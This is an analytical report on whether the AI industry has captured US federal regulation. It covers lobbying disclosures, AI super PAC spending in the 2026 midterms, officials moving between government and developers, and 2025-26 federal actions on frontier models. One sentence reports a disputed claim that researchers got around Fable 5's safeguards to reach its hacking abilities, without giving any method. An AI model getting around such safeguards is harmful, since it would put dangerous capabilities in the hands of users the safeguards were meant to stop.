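Deciding what counted as a mechanism also took a lot of judgement. Two researchers labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label that either of them still thought the evidence did not support. This will have corrected some mistakes, but another team might have settled on different labels.

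A more basic problem is that evading the law is not in itself capture. A company that trains a model on pirated books may be breaking copyright law, but doing so does not change policy. The researchers found companies disregarding existing laws in 17 percent of articles and misinterpreting them in 14 percent, so this problem affects a substantial part of their results.

Lawbreaking can later lead to capture. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described an "Uber model", in which a company disrupts a regulated business until officials have to legalise what it does. That would be capture if the new rules harmed the public, but a report of the original violation can't show that capture followed. The list also includes governments adopting the industry's framing. An official who says that regulation slows innovation may have heard this from a company or believed it for decades.

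Birhane and colleagues call their work descriptive and say it does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They also acknowledge that their choice of articles may have biased the results, and that influence on the media may affect even a reliable news agency. They go further than these limits allow when they conclude that their findings show "the breadth and depth of regulatory capture" and that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency. The findings do show that reporters often describe conduct that could contribute to capture.

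Both research teams found that companies often try to shape how officials and the public think about AI, and recorded similar arguments about innovation and national rivalry. This agreement is some evidence that the findings are right because the methods were so different, but it is not fully independent, since Birhane and colleagues reviewed the results of the earlier interviews. The teams' findings differ most on lobbying, which came up as important in 13 of 17 interviews but appeared in only about 12 of 100 articles. People who work in policy are probably the better source on lobbying, since some of them attend the dinners and meetings that reporters miss.

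### What companies tell the government in public

Public comments are easier to study than private meetings. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They studied "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision by supplying large amounts of complex technical material. Research on toxic-substance rules had found that regulated firms supplied most of the detailed comments, so one might expect AI companies to do the same.

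Businesses cited less evidence than any other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses, which suggests that some companies leave legal citations to their trade associations. Organisations of all kinds cited their own work, but 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55 percent of these self-citations, and only ten of the 38 were businesses.

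Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone allow information capture. This fits the 2024 interviews, in which only one expert mentioned companies overwhelming officials with information. But citations don't fully measure what officials learn from a comment. A developer that tells an agency how its unreleased model performed on a test may have nothing to cite. Tran and colleagues also could not measure how the comments affected regulators, because many of the requests have not led to any rule. They suggest that companies may be calling for "evidence-based policymaking" as a delaying tactic, but companies' motives can't be determined by counting citations.

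Congressional testimony is better evidence of whether legislators repeat what companies tell them. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. Executives and senators often shared three beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies developing it advance American values. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said that OpenAI hoped to build tools that could one day help cure cancer, but that its current systems could not. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

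Another of Leach's examples is less convincing. An executive from the chip company Nvidia said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so he cannot have taken the idea from that testimony. Senators may have picked up such beliefs from the industry earlier, or from the same public debate that executives follow. A legislator can also share the industry's optimism and still support regulation, as Blumenthal does as a lead sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act.

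The largest collection of comments concerns the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's national AI strategy. The White House published 10,068 comments in April 2025. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of them closely and used a language model to classify all of them by author and outlook. Technology companies generally wanted American leadership, light regulation and federal preemption of state laws. These positions support the interviewees' expectation that the industry would mostly push for weak rules.

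The companies disagreed on many other issues. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon emphasised rapid development, while Microsoft and IBM wanted voluntary standards to help the public trust AI. Anthropic said that the government should require developers to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks. It also wanted export restrictions on some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, whereas Meta opposed restrictions on weights that developers release openly. A policy that suits one developer may therefore be one that another opposed, so evidence about "the industry" as a whole may not show which companies got what they wanted.

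Public submissions may also make companies look more willing to accept regulation than they are. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that publicly support regulating general-purpose AI are much less supportive in private.

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in the submissions with those in the finished plan. It found that the plan mostly reflected private-sector concerns about security, policy and development, and gave less attention to how AI would affect people's lives, which individuals had worried about more. This comparison comes closer than the other studies to connecting what companies wanted with what the government did.

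But the administration had chosen its direction before it asked for comments. President Trump ordered the plan on January 23, 2025, two weeks before the request went out. NITRD, the federal computing-research office that published the responses, says one of the plan's aims is to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation". Companies may have helped persuade the administration to take this direction before January, but the comments they submitted in February and March are not evidence that they did.

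## What lobbying, election and personnel records show

Companies choose what to put in a public comment, but federal law requires them to report some of their spending on private lobbying and elections. These reports are a more exact record than interviews or news articles of who tried to influence policy and roughly how hard, but they contain much less information about how officials responded.

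### What disclosure law reveals and hides

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbying firms and companies with their own lobbyists to file quarterly reports. The reports must include the total earned or spent on lobbying, the lobbyists' names, the bills and topics they lobbied on, and the chambers or agencies they contacted. Filers don't have to name the officials they met or say what they asked for. A report that lists "preemption of state AI laws" therefore looks the same whether the client supports or opposes preemption.

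Someone counts as a client's lobbyist only if they contact officials more than once and spend at least a fifth of the time they work for that client on lobbying. A chief executive who has dinner with the president usually falls outside the definition, and so do consultants who plan a campaign but leave the meetings to others. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the example of TurbineOne, a defence AI company that gets advice on AI messaging from the lobbying firm Forbes Tate. Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody discloses the fees.

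Lobbyists also don't have to divide their income by topic. Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms received almost $130 million in 2025 for work related to AI, but some of that paid for work on other subjects listed in the same reports. The total excludes what companies spent on in-house lobbyists.

Election law is stricter in some ways. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. It has to name its donors and report what it spends for or against each candidate. Nonprofits usually don't have to name their donors, even when they pass money to a super PAC. Payments can also be hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that The Intercept found that Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group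 alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

### Lobbyists and lobbying budgets

The most quoted figure on AI lobbying comes from the consumer group Public Citizen. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, searched federal reports for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found that 3,570 people, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on at least one of these in 2025, up from 1,332, or 11 percent, in 2022. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the lobbying assignments in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce used the most lobbyists, 91.

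This total counts a lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year the same as one who worked on nothing else. Intuit, which makes tax software, ranks fourth, ahead of Amazon. The total is therefore a better measure of how many industries now have an interest in AI policy than of how many people represent frontier developers. Fortune (2026) reported a narrower count of 307 lobbyists for six AI and technology companies in the first quarter of 2026.

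Tanglis and O’Grady's figures don't establish their claim that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Congress also passed no general AI law from 2020 to 2022, when the number of lobbyists was flat. Lobbyists tend to arrive when legislators start writing bills, so some of the increase probably resulted from Congress taking more interest in AI.

Spending by individual companies is easier to interpret. The 2025 figures in the table come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

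| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.6 million | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2 million | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | just over $1 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million or less | $1.2 million |

The older companies still spend the most on lobbying, but OpenAI and Anthropic account for much of the growth. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier.

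POGO's total isn't comparable with the table. POGO describes $7.5 million as a 23 percent rise on the second quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for that quarter, but the three companies' figures in the table add up to $4.4 million. The difference may come from fees companies pay to outside lobbying firms. As LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains, a company's own total is supposed to include those fees already, so adding the firms' reports to it counts the same money twice.

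AI companies' lobbying spending is tiny relative to their size. Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Its revenue that year was about $201 billion, so it spent 13 cents on lobbying for every $1,000 it took in. Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. These companies could afford to spend ten times as much on lobbying if they thought it would help.

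AI also accounts for a small part of federal lobbying spending. LegiList puts the total for 2025 at $5.33 billion, about 40 times what lobbying firms earned from AI work. By number of lobbyists, however, Tanglis and O'Grady calculate that AI would have ranked fourth among lobbying issues that year, behind the federal budget, taxes and health but ahead of defence and energy. Some of this lobbying is directed against AI developers. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants copyright protection from them, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and a songwriters' society paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did, according to Bloomberg Government.

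A rise in lobbying can also be a response to pressure from the government. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the quarter when the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off access to the company's newest models. OpenAI set its own spending record in the same quarter, while the government was delaying the release of its latest model. If lobbying had already made the regulator friendly to these two companies, the government would not have taken these actions.

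Nvidia is the clearest case of policy moving towards a company that had sharply increased its lobbying. US export controls barred it from selling its most advanced chips to China, costing it an estimated $50 billion in sales. Nvidia raised its lobbying budget from about $640,000 to $4.9 million in 2025, and the administration later approved sales of sophisticated AI chips there. But with that much at stake, Nvidia had good reason to lobby even if it expected almost no effect. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also made his case to President Trump in person, and some officials independently believed that China would be easier to manage if it depended on American chips.

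### Who pays for the election committees

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The donors had different aims, and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts them into camps by what they believe and who funds them.

| Committees | Main funders | What they want |
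|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna ($25 million) | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides state AI laws |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to an associated nonprofit); Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers |
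| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI industry employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make support from the AI industry a liability for candidates |

Leading the Future and Public First each have one arm that backs Democrats and another that backs Republicans. According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), Leading the Future aims to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promote them. Its OpenAI-linked money came from the Brockmans personally. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave to Public First as a company but stipulated that its donations to the nonprofit could not pay for election work. That condition may matter less than it appears, because a nonprofit that receives $40 million for other work can spend more of its remaining money on elections.

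Meta has concentrated on state elections, so most of its election spending doesn't appear in the federal totals. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company was preparing to spend $65 million through several committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project. Meta wants to elect state legislators who will not write their own AI rules. This matters for federal oversight too, because state laws give Congress models to copy or rules to override.

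Gage reports that committees favouring stricter AI rules spent $44.4 million supporting or opposing congressional candidates, while those favouring lighter rules spent $27.9 million. For this kind of spending, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The totals are uncertain, since Molly White, a writer who tracks technology money in politics, arrives at $79 million for all AI super PACs. They also exclude a lot of other spending. Leading the Future raised more than $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the election, so it must have spent about $50 million on things other than congressional candidates.

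Anthropic, a frontier developer with its own commercial interests, is among those who want stricter rules. It may believe in the rules and also expect to cope with them better than its rivals, as in Yandle's story of the bootleggers and Baptists. Its donations, like Brockman's, are evidence that it wants to influence policy.

The Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, and technology executives donated millions to his reconstruction of the White House's East Wing, according to Bloomberg Government. Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's early spending on the administration produced clear "returns" in influence over policy. The timing fits that claim, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the donors supported a president whose views on regulation they already liked.

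### The Bores race

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's disclosure law for large frontier developers. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th district in Manhattan. Democrats nearly always win the seat, so the June primary was likely to decide the election. Leading the Future made him its first big target.

Sledge found that the two main AI networks spent $50.7 million on all primaries, including $21.3 million for and against Bores. Fortune (2026) puts the Bores total at $27 million because it also counts smaller groups that supported him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state assembly member, who won with 39 percent of the vote.

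Bores, a legislator who had regulated the AI industry, lost even though most of the AI money in the race supported him. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat him, while his supporters spent roughly $13 million by the narrower count and $19 million by the wider one. Lasher had other advantages, including his past work for the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler. The loss is therefore not clear evidence that industry spending defeated Bores, because nobody knows how he would have done if both networks had stayed out of the race.

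Leading the Future also gained little from the result. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety himself, and on election night he told the companies that he wouldn't take his cues "from either of you". Unlike Bores, he supports a moratorium on new data centres. An article reposted by the advocacy group Encode quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, as saying it wasn't crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores. The network's election-night statement didn't mention Bores by name.

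The larger goal of the Leading the Future network was a Congress less inclined to regulate AI, and replacing Bores with Lasher did not advance it. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The tracker run by White's newsletter, Citation Needed, would still count the race as a success for Leading the Future, because it marks a committee's goal as achieved when a candidate the committee opposed loses, which is a reasonable rule for counting elections.

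### Safe and contested seats in November

*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats won both the House and the Senate on November 3, 2026. Nearly every group that spent on the elections could point to some victories, because a group can raise its success rate by supporting candidates who are sure to win.

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that served as a model for Leading the Future, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which forecasters considered its candidate a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which rewards loyal politicians and makes the super PAC look powerful.

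In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), White reported that the two industries had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election, and had spent $74.7 million on the losing side. More than $64 million of this was cryptocurrency money spent on one race, the Ohio Senate contest that Sherrod Brown won. The overall result therefore mostly reflects cryptocurrency spending, though it is often quoted as a verdict on AI money.

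The AI committees mostly avoided close races. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. It entered three competitive general elections and lost all of them:

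- In South Carolina's Senate race it backed Darline Graham, a Republican, who lost to Annie Andrews. Andrews had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Estimates of what the network spent range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million.
- In Montana's 1st district it backed Aaron Flint, also a Republican, with about $590,000.
- In North Carolina's 1st district it had spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary. Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her in the general election.

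Public First's record was mixed. Gage lists four Democrats it supported, all of whom won, and five Republicans, four of whom lost. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together had the best record. All 11 of their targets lost, although that total includes Jon Husted in Ohio twice because both groups targeted him.

The candidates' parties explain most of this. Leading the Future's three losing candidates were Republicans, as were four of Public First's losing candidates and nearly all the candidates the other two groups targeted. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the money's effect is hard to separate from the national swing. Without these committees' spending, the results might have been almost the same. The election therefore doesn't show that money for lighter rules repels voters or that money for stricter rules attracts them. It does show that a few million dollars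 could not save a Republican candidate in a very bad year for the party.

After the results, Leading the Future said it was committed to "a multi-cycle effort" and looked ahead to 2028. Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", and one of its leaders, Brad Carson, said, "We showed our might." Neither committee said much about the Republicans it had backed. Sam Altman of OpenAI had been more candid in October, when he said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

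Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Gage cites an exit poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But data centres raise concerns about electricity bills and land, so someone who votes against one may have no opinion on safety tests for frontier models.

### Moves between government and the AI industry

Two federal conflict-of-interest laws matter most for the revolving door. One makes it a crime for executive branch officials to work on a matter that affects their own finances, unless an ethics official grants a written waiver. The other permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific contract, case or similar matter that they worked on personally, and it imposes on senior officials the one-year lobbying ban that Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied. President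 Biden's appointees had signed a pledge with longer limits, but President Trump revoked the order behind it on his first day back in office. None of these rules bars officials from taking a job with a company they used to oversee.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, is the best-known example of someone who came from the industry. He became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025 and kept his position at his firm, Craft Ventures. He could do both because he was a special government employee, a category for people who serve no more than 130 days in a year. The conflict-of-interest law still applied to him, so the White House counsel's office gave him one waiver for cryptocurrency and another for AI. According to the waivers, he had sold or was selling most of the relevant holdings, and the rest were too small to be likely to affect his work.

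The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks still had 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money. He left the post in March 2026, after using up his allotted days, to become co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council can advise the president but cannot make policy. Its members included Huang, Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

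A waiver makes a conflict of interest legal but doesn't remove the official's financial interest. It is hard to tell whether that interest changed Sacks's advice, because he had argued for light regulation on his podcast for years, and Trump presumably chose him partly for that reason. An investor with the same opinions but no AI holdings might have given the same advice. Kwak's idea of cultural capture fits this case at least as well as bribery does, because officials with a background in venture capital are likely to find investors' arguments natural.

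Other appointees had similar backgrounds. Sriram Krishnan became a White House adviser on AI after leaving Andreessen Horowitz, the firm whose founders later gave $50 million to Leading the Future. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, worked between his two periods in government for Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for developers. Andreessen himself has advised Trump informally, which gave his firm a way to reach the White House without lobbyists. The firm still paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025, more than three times as much as the year before, according to Bloomberg Government.

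Officials have also moved from government to the developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), joined Anthropic after leaving in early 2025. Under her leadership, the institute had signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time. Dealing with a future employer is the kind of overlap that worried the researchers who studied patent examiners, but there is no public evidence that the institute favoured either company. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, also joined Anthropic to work on national security policy. OpenAI hired a former Trump adviser to lead its global energy policy.

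Moves like these may give companies useful contacts, but they also give both sides skills they need. Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions before he founded a nonprofit and then became head of AI safety at the institute. A rule against hiring anyone who had ever worked for a developer would have excluded him, one of the few people qualified for the job.

Former legislators and energy regulators have taken similar jobs. Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator, and Garret Graves, a former congressman, lead the AI Infrastructure Coalition, whose members include Meta, Microsoft and Google. Richard Glick used to chair the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which strongly influences how data centres get electricity. His consulting firm now represents the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, in negotiations over rules for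 the largest US power market. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that this work doesn't appear in lobbying reports.

They also list Neil Chatterjee, another former chairman of the commission, who advises a company that makes software for electric utilities. His connection to AI policy is weak. Lists of revolving-door cases tend to grow by including weak cases like this one, and a long list can look more damning than its entries justify.

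### What the money bought

These records leave little doubt that AI companies and their investors are trying to shape federal policy. Leading the Future announced its aims openly. Access is also easy to document. Axios reported that in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department.

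There is much less evidence that this effort changed policy. The side favoring lighter rules did not win the contested races, and Congress has not passed the preemption law that Leading the Future wants. The companies also funded campaigns against each other. In Colorado's 8th district, Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, who lost. White counts this as a win for the industry's side but notes that the other AI committees probably did not welcome it. A legislator who disappoints one developer may gain another's support, which weakens the threat either can make.

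However, a committee can influence Congress without winning an election, or even spending money on one. Suppose a House member sees a 5 percent chance that sponsoring an audit bill would provoke an $8 million campaign against her, and thinks such a campaign would add 10 percentage points to her risk of defeat. Sponsoring the bill then raises her expected risk of defeat by half a percentage point. That is too little to deter someone who cares about the issue, but it might deter someone only mildly interested. If she leaves the bill to somebody else, there will be no donation, advertisement or lobbying report to explain why.

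The threat works only while politicians believe it. After the 2024 election, Fairshake took credit for removing Brown from the Senate, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, boasted that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Brown's return has made that claim harder to believe. White argues that much of these committees' power in Congress came from fear, which legislators now have less reason to feel. If the member in the example decides that $8 million would add only two percentage points to her risk of defeat, the expected increase in that risk from sponsoring the bill falls to a tenth of a point.

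Candidates in 2026 were willing to attack the industry in public. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two such advertisements from Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message, so it has a reason to emphasise the message's popularity. But campaigns usually test a message before paying to broadcast it, and so many of them probably did not misjudge their voters.

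But an advertisement about billionaires or data centres commits a candidate to very little. The legislative decisions that matter most to frontier developers will concern details few voters examine, such as the definition of a covered model or the wording of a preemption clause. Public hostility gives legislators little guidance on these details, and a well-informed lobbyist is likely to be present when they are discussed. The AI committees' own advertisements seldom mention AI, which Fortune (2026) called a "coy strategy" in its report on the Illinois primaries in March. Voters who don't know that the industry supported a candidate cannot hold the candidate to account for it.

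Money spent in safe seats may matter more than the win rates indicate. Leading the Future could not have changed those results, so it was presumably trying to buy goodwill or a reputation for generosity. Most of the members it helped will still be in Congress when an AI bill comes to a vote. If gratitude or deterrence affects their conduct, members who received support or face a difficult primary should be less likely to sponsor strict bills than colleagues with similar views, and the gap should have widened after Leading the Future launched in August 2025. This comparison would be imperfect because the committees choose to support people who already agree with them.

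## What federal officials did about frontier models in 2025 and 2026

Industry money matters for capture only if it changes what officials do. In 2025 federal officials mostly did what AI companies had asked for, repealing one set of requirements and declining to write others. In 2026, after Anthropic built a model unusually good at finding software flaws, officials held back or withdrew releases by two leading developers. They published almost no rules for doing so, and the Defense Department was fighting Anthropic in court at the same time.

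### From required reports to voluntary tests

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and share safety test results. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Congress had written the law with military supplies in mind, and technology groups threatened to challenge the order, according to the news site NOTUS. President Trump repealed the order on January 20, 2025, before any court ruled on the matter. He had promised the repeal in his campaign, so by Carpenter and Moss's reasoning it is unlikely to be a case of capture, even if developers liked it.

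The Commerce Department then dropped a Biden-era rule that would have controlled exports of advanced models' weights. In May 2025 it said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In December Trump signed an order against state AI laws.

That left the testing agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the original two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, as giving the government access to major new models before and after release. Because the agreements are voluntary, they are legally safe but give the government no right to see anything. The paper points out that the original two did not provide for public reporting of the tests and did not cover every frontier developer.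 The agreements that NIST added in May 2026 narrowed the gap in developer coverage.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department used Anthropic's models on classified systems, and in early 2026 it demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work within about a day.

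Congress created the supply-chain designation to keep adversaries from sabotaging government systems through the products the government buys. Using it against an American company that had openly refused some contract terms stretched that purpose. The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case.

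Neither was a final ruling. The administration was still fighting the case that summer, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress. But Lin's finding is about the best evidence of retaliation in the record, because a judge reached it after hearing both sides.

### The June executive order

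In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose ability to find software vulnerabilities alarmed intelligence officials and the cybersecurity industry. Until then the administration had talked about AI safety mainly as an obstacle, but it began drafting an order on reviewing such models.

Trump planned to sign the executive order on May 21 with technology executives present, but called off the event. According to Newsday, he told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) cites reports that Trump changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other industry leaders. The version he signed on June 2 cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's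 description of this as the industry's "latest victory".

An unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited Sacks with the shorter window and with keeping the review voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory. Accounts conflict on whether the abandoned draft would have required a review. Tech Jack Solutions describes a mandatory 90-day review, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says developers would have submitted their models voluntarily.

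The final text of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models" using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would therefore fall outside the order. Developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

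Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners, although many news reports described it as a review before public release. The order does not limit how long those partners may then have exclusive access to the model.

The order cites no statute, and it needs none because it does not require companies to do anything. A mandatory version would have needed one, and according to the same Just Security article, courts would probably have blocked it quickly. The voluntary order avoids that legal risk, but it lets developers decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service also warns that 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

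Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause only limits how officials may interpret that section of the order, although it reads like a promise that the government will not block releases. It did not affect powers the Commerce Department already had under other laws.

Three days later Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The government became an eager customer for the same models it was preparing to review. As a customer, it had reasons to want the models early and to stay on good terms with their developers.

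### How an export-control letter stopped a domestic release

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy later filed in a lawsuit for federal records. By the end of the day, nobody in the United States or abroad could use either model.

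Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person, including those inside the United States.

Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even on American soil. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco reads a controlled blueprint, her employer has exported it to Canada. By the same logic, a Canadian in San Francisco who typed a question into Fable 5 would be receiving an export. Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones at short notice, and some of its own staff were foreign nationals, so a rule about foreigners also left it with no lawful way to serve Americans.

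Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Both grounds have problems:

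- The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name one.
- Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives answers, not the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote access to software was not an export, and that advice is still on its website. A bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none.
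- The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter required a licence for users from all of them.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the statute. The government withdrew the order before the end of the month, which may have left the court little to decide. If so, the department can use the same reading of the law again even though no judge has ruled on it.

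The factual case for the order is also disputed. Mayer Brown reports that an unnamed American company told senior officials that researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and reach its hacking abilities. Anthropic, defending its own product, answered in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Mayer Brown criticizes the legal reasoning but thinks the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis to the government's fear of foreign intelligence services.

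Anthropic also said it had worked with the US government, among others, to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Officials had therefore had a chance to examine the model, but the Commerce Secretary still withdrew it after someone outside government raised an alarm. Either the earlier tests missed something important or the later reaction was disproportionate, and outsiders can't tell which without the government's evidence.

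On June 26 Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The shutdown had lasted 18 days.

### OpenAI's delayed release and the unpublished framework

Also on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had asked it to start with a limited release. Sam Altman called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly.

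No statute required OpenAI to wait, and officials did not publicly cite one. A request needs no legal basis and gives a company no order to appeal. OpenAI could have refused, but two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had shut down its main rival's best models in an evening. OpenAI described the limited launch as a short-term step while it helped the administration develop a "repeatable process" for later releases.

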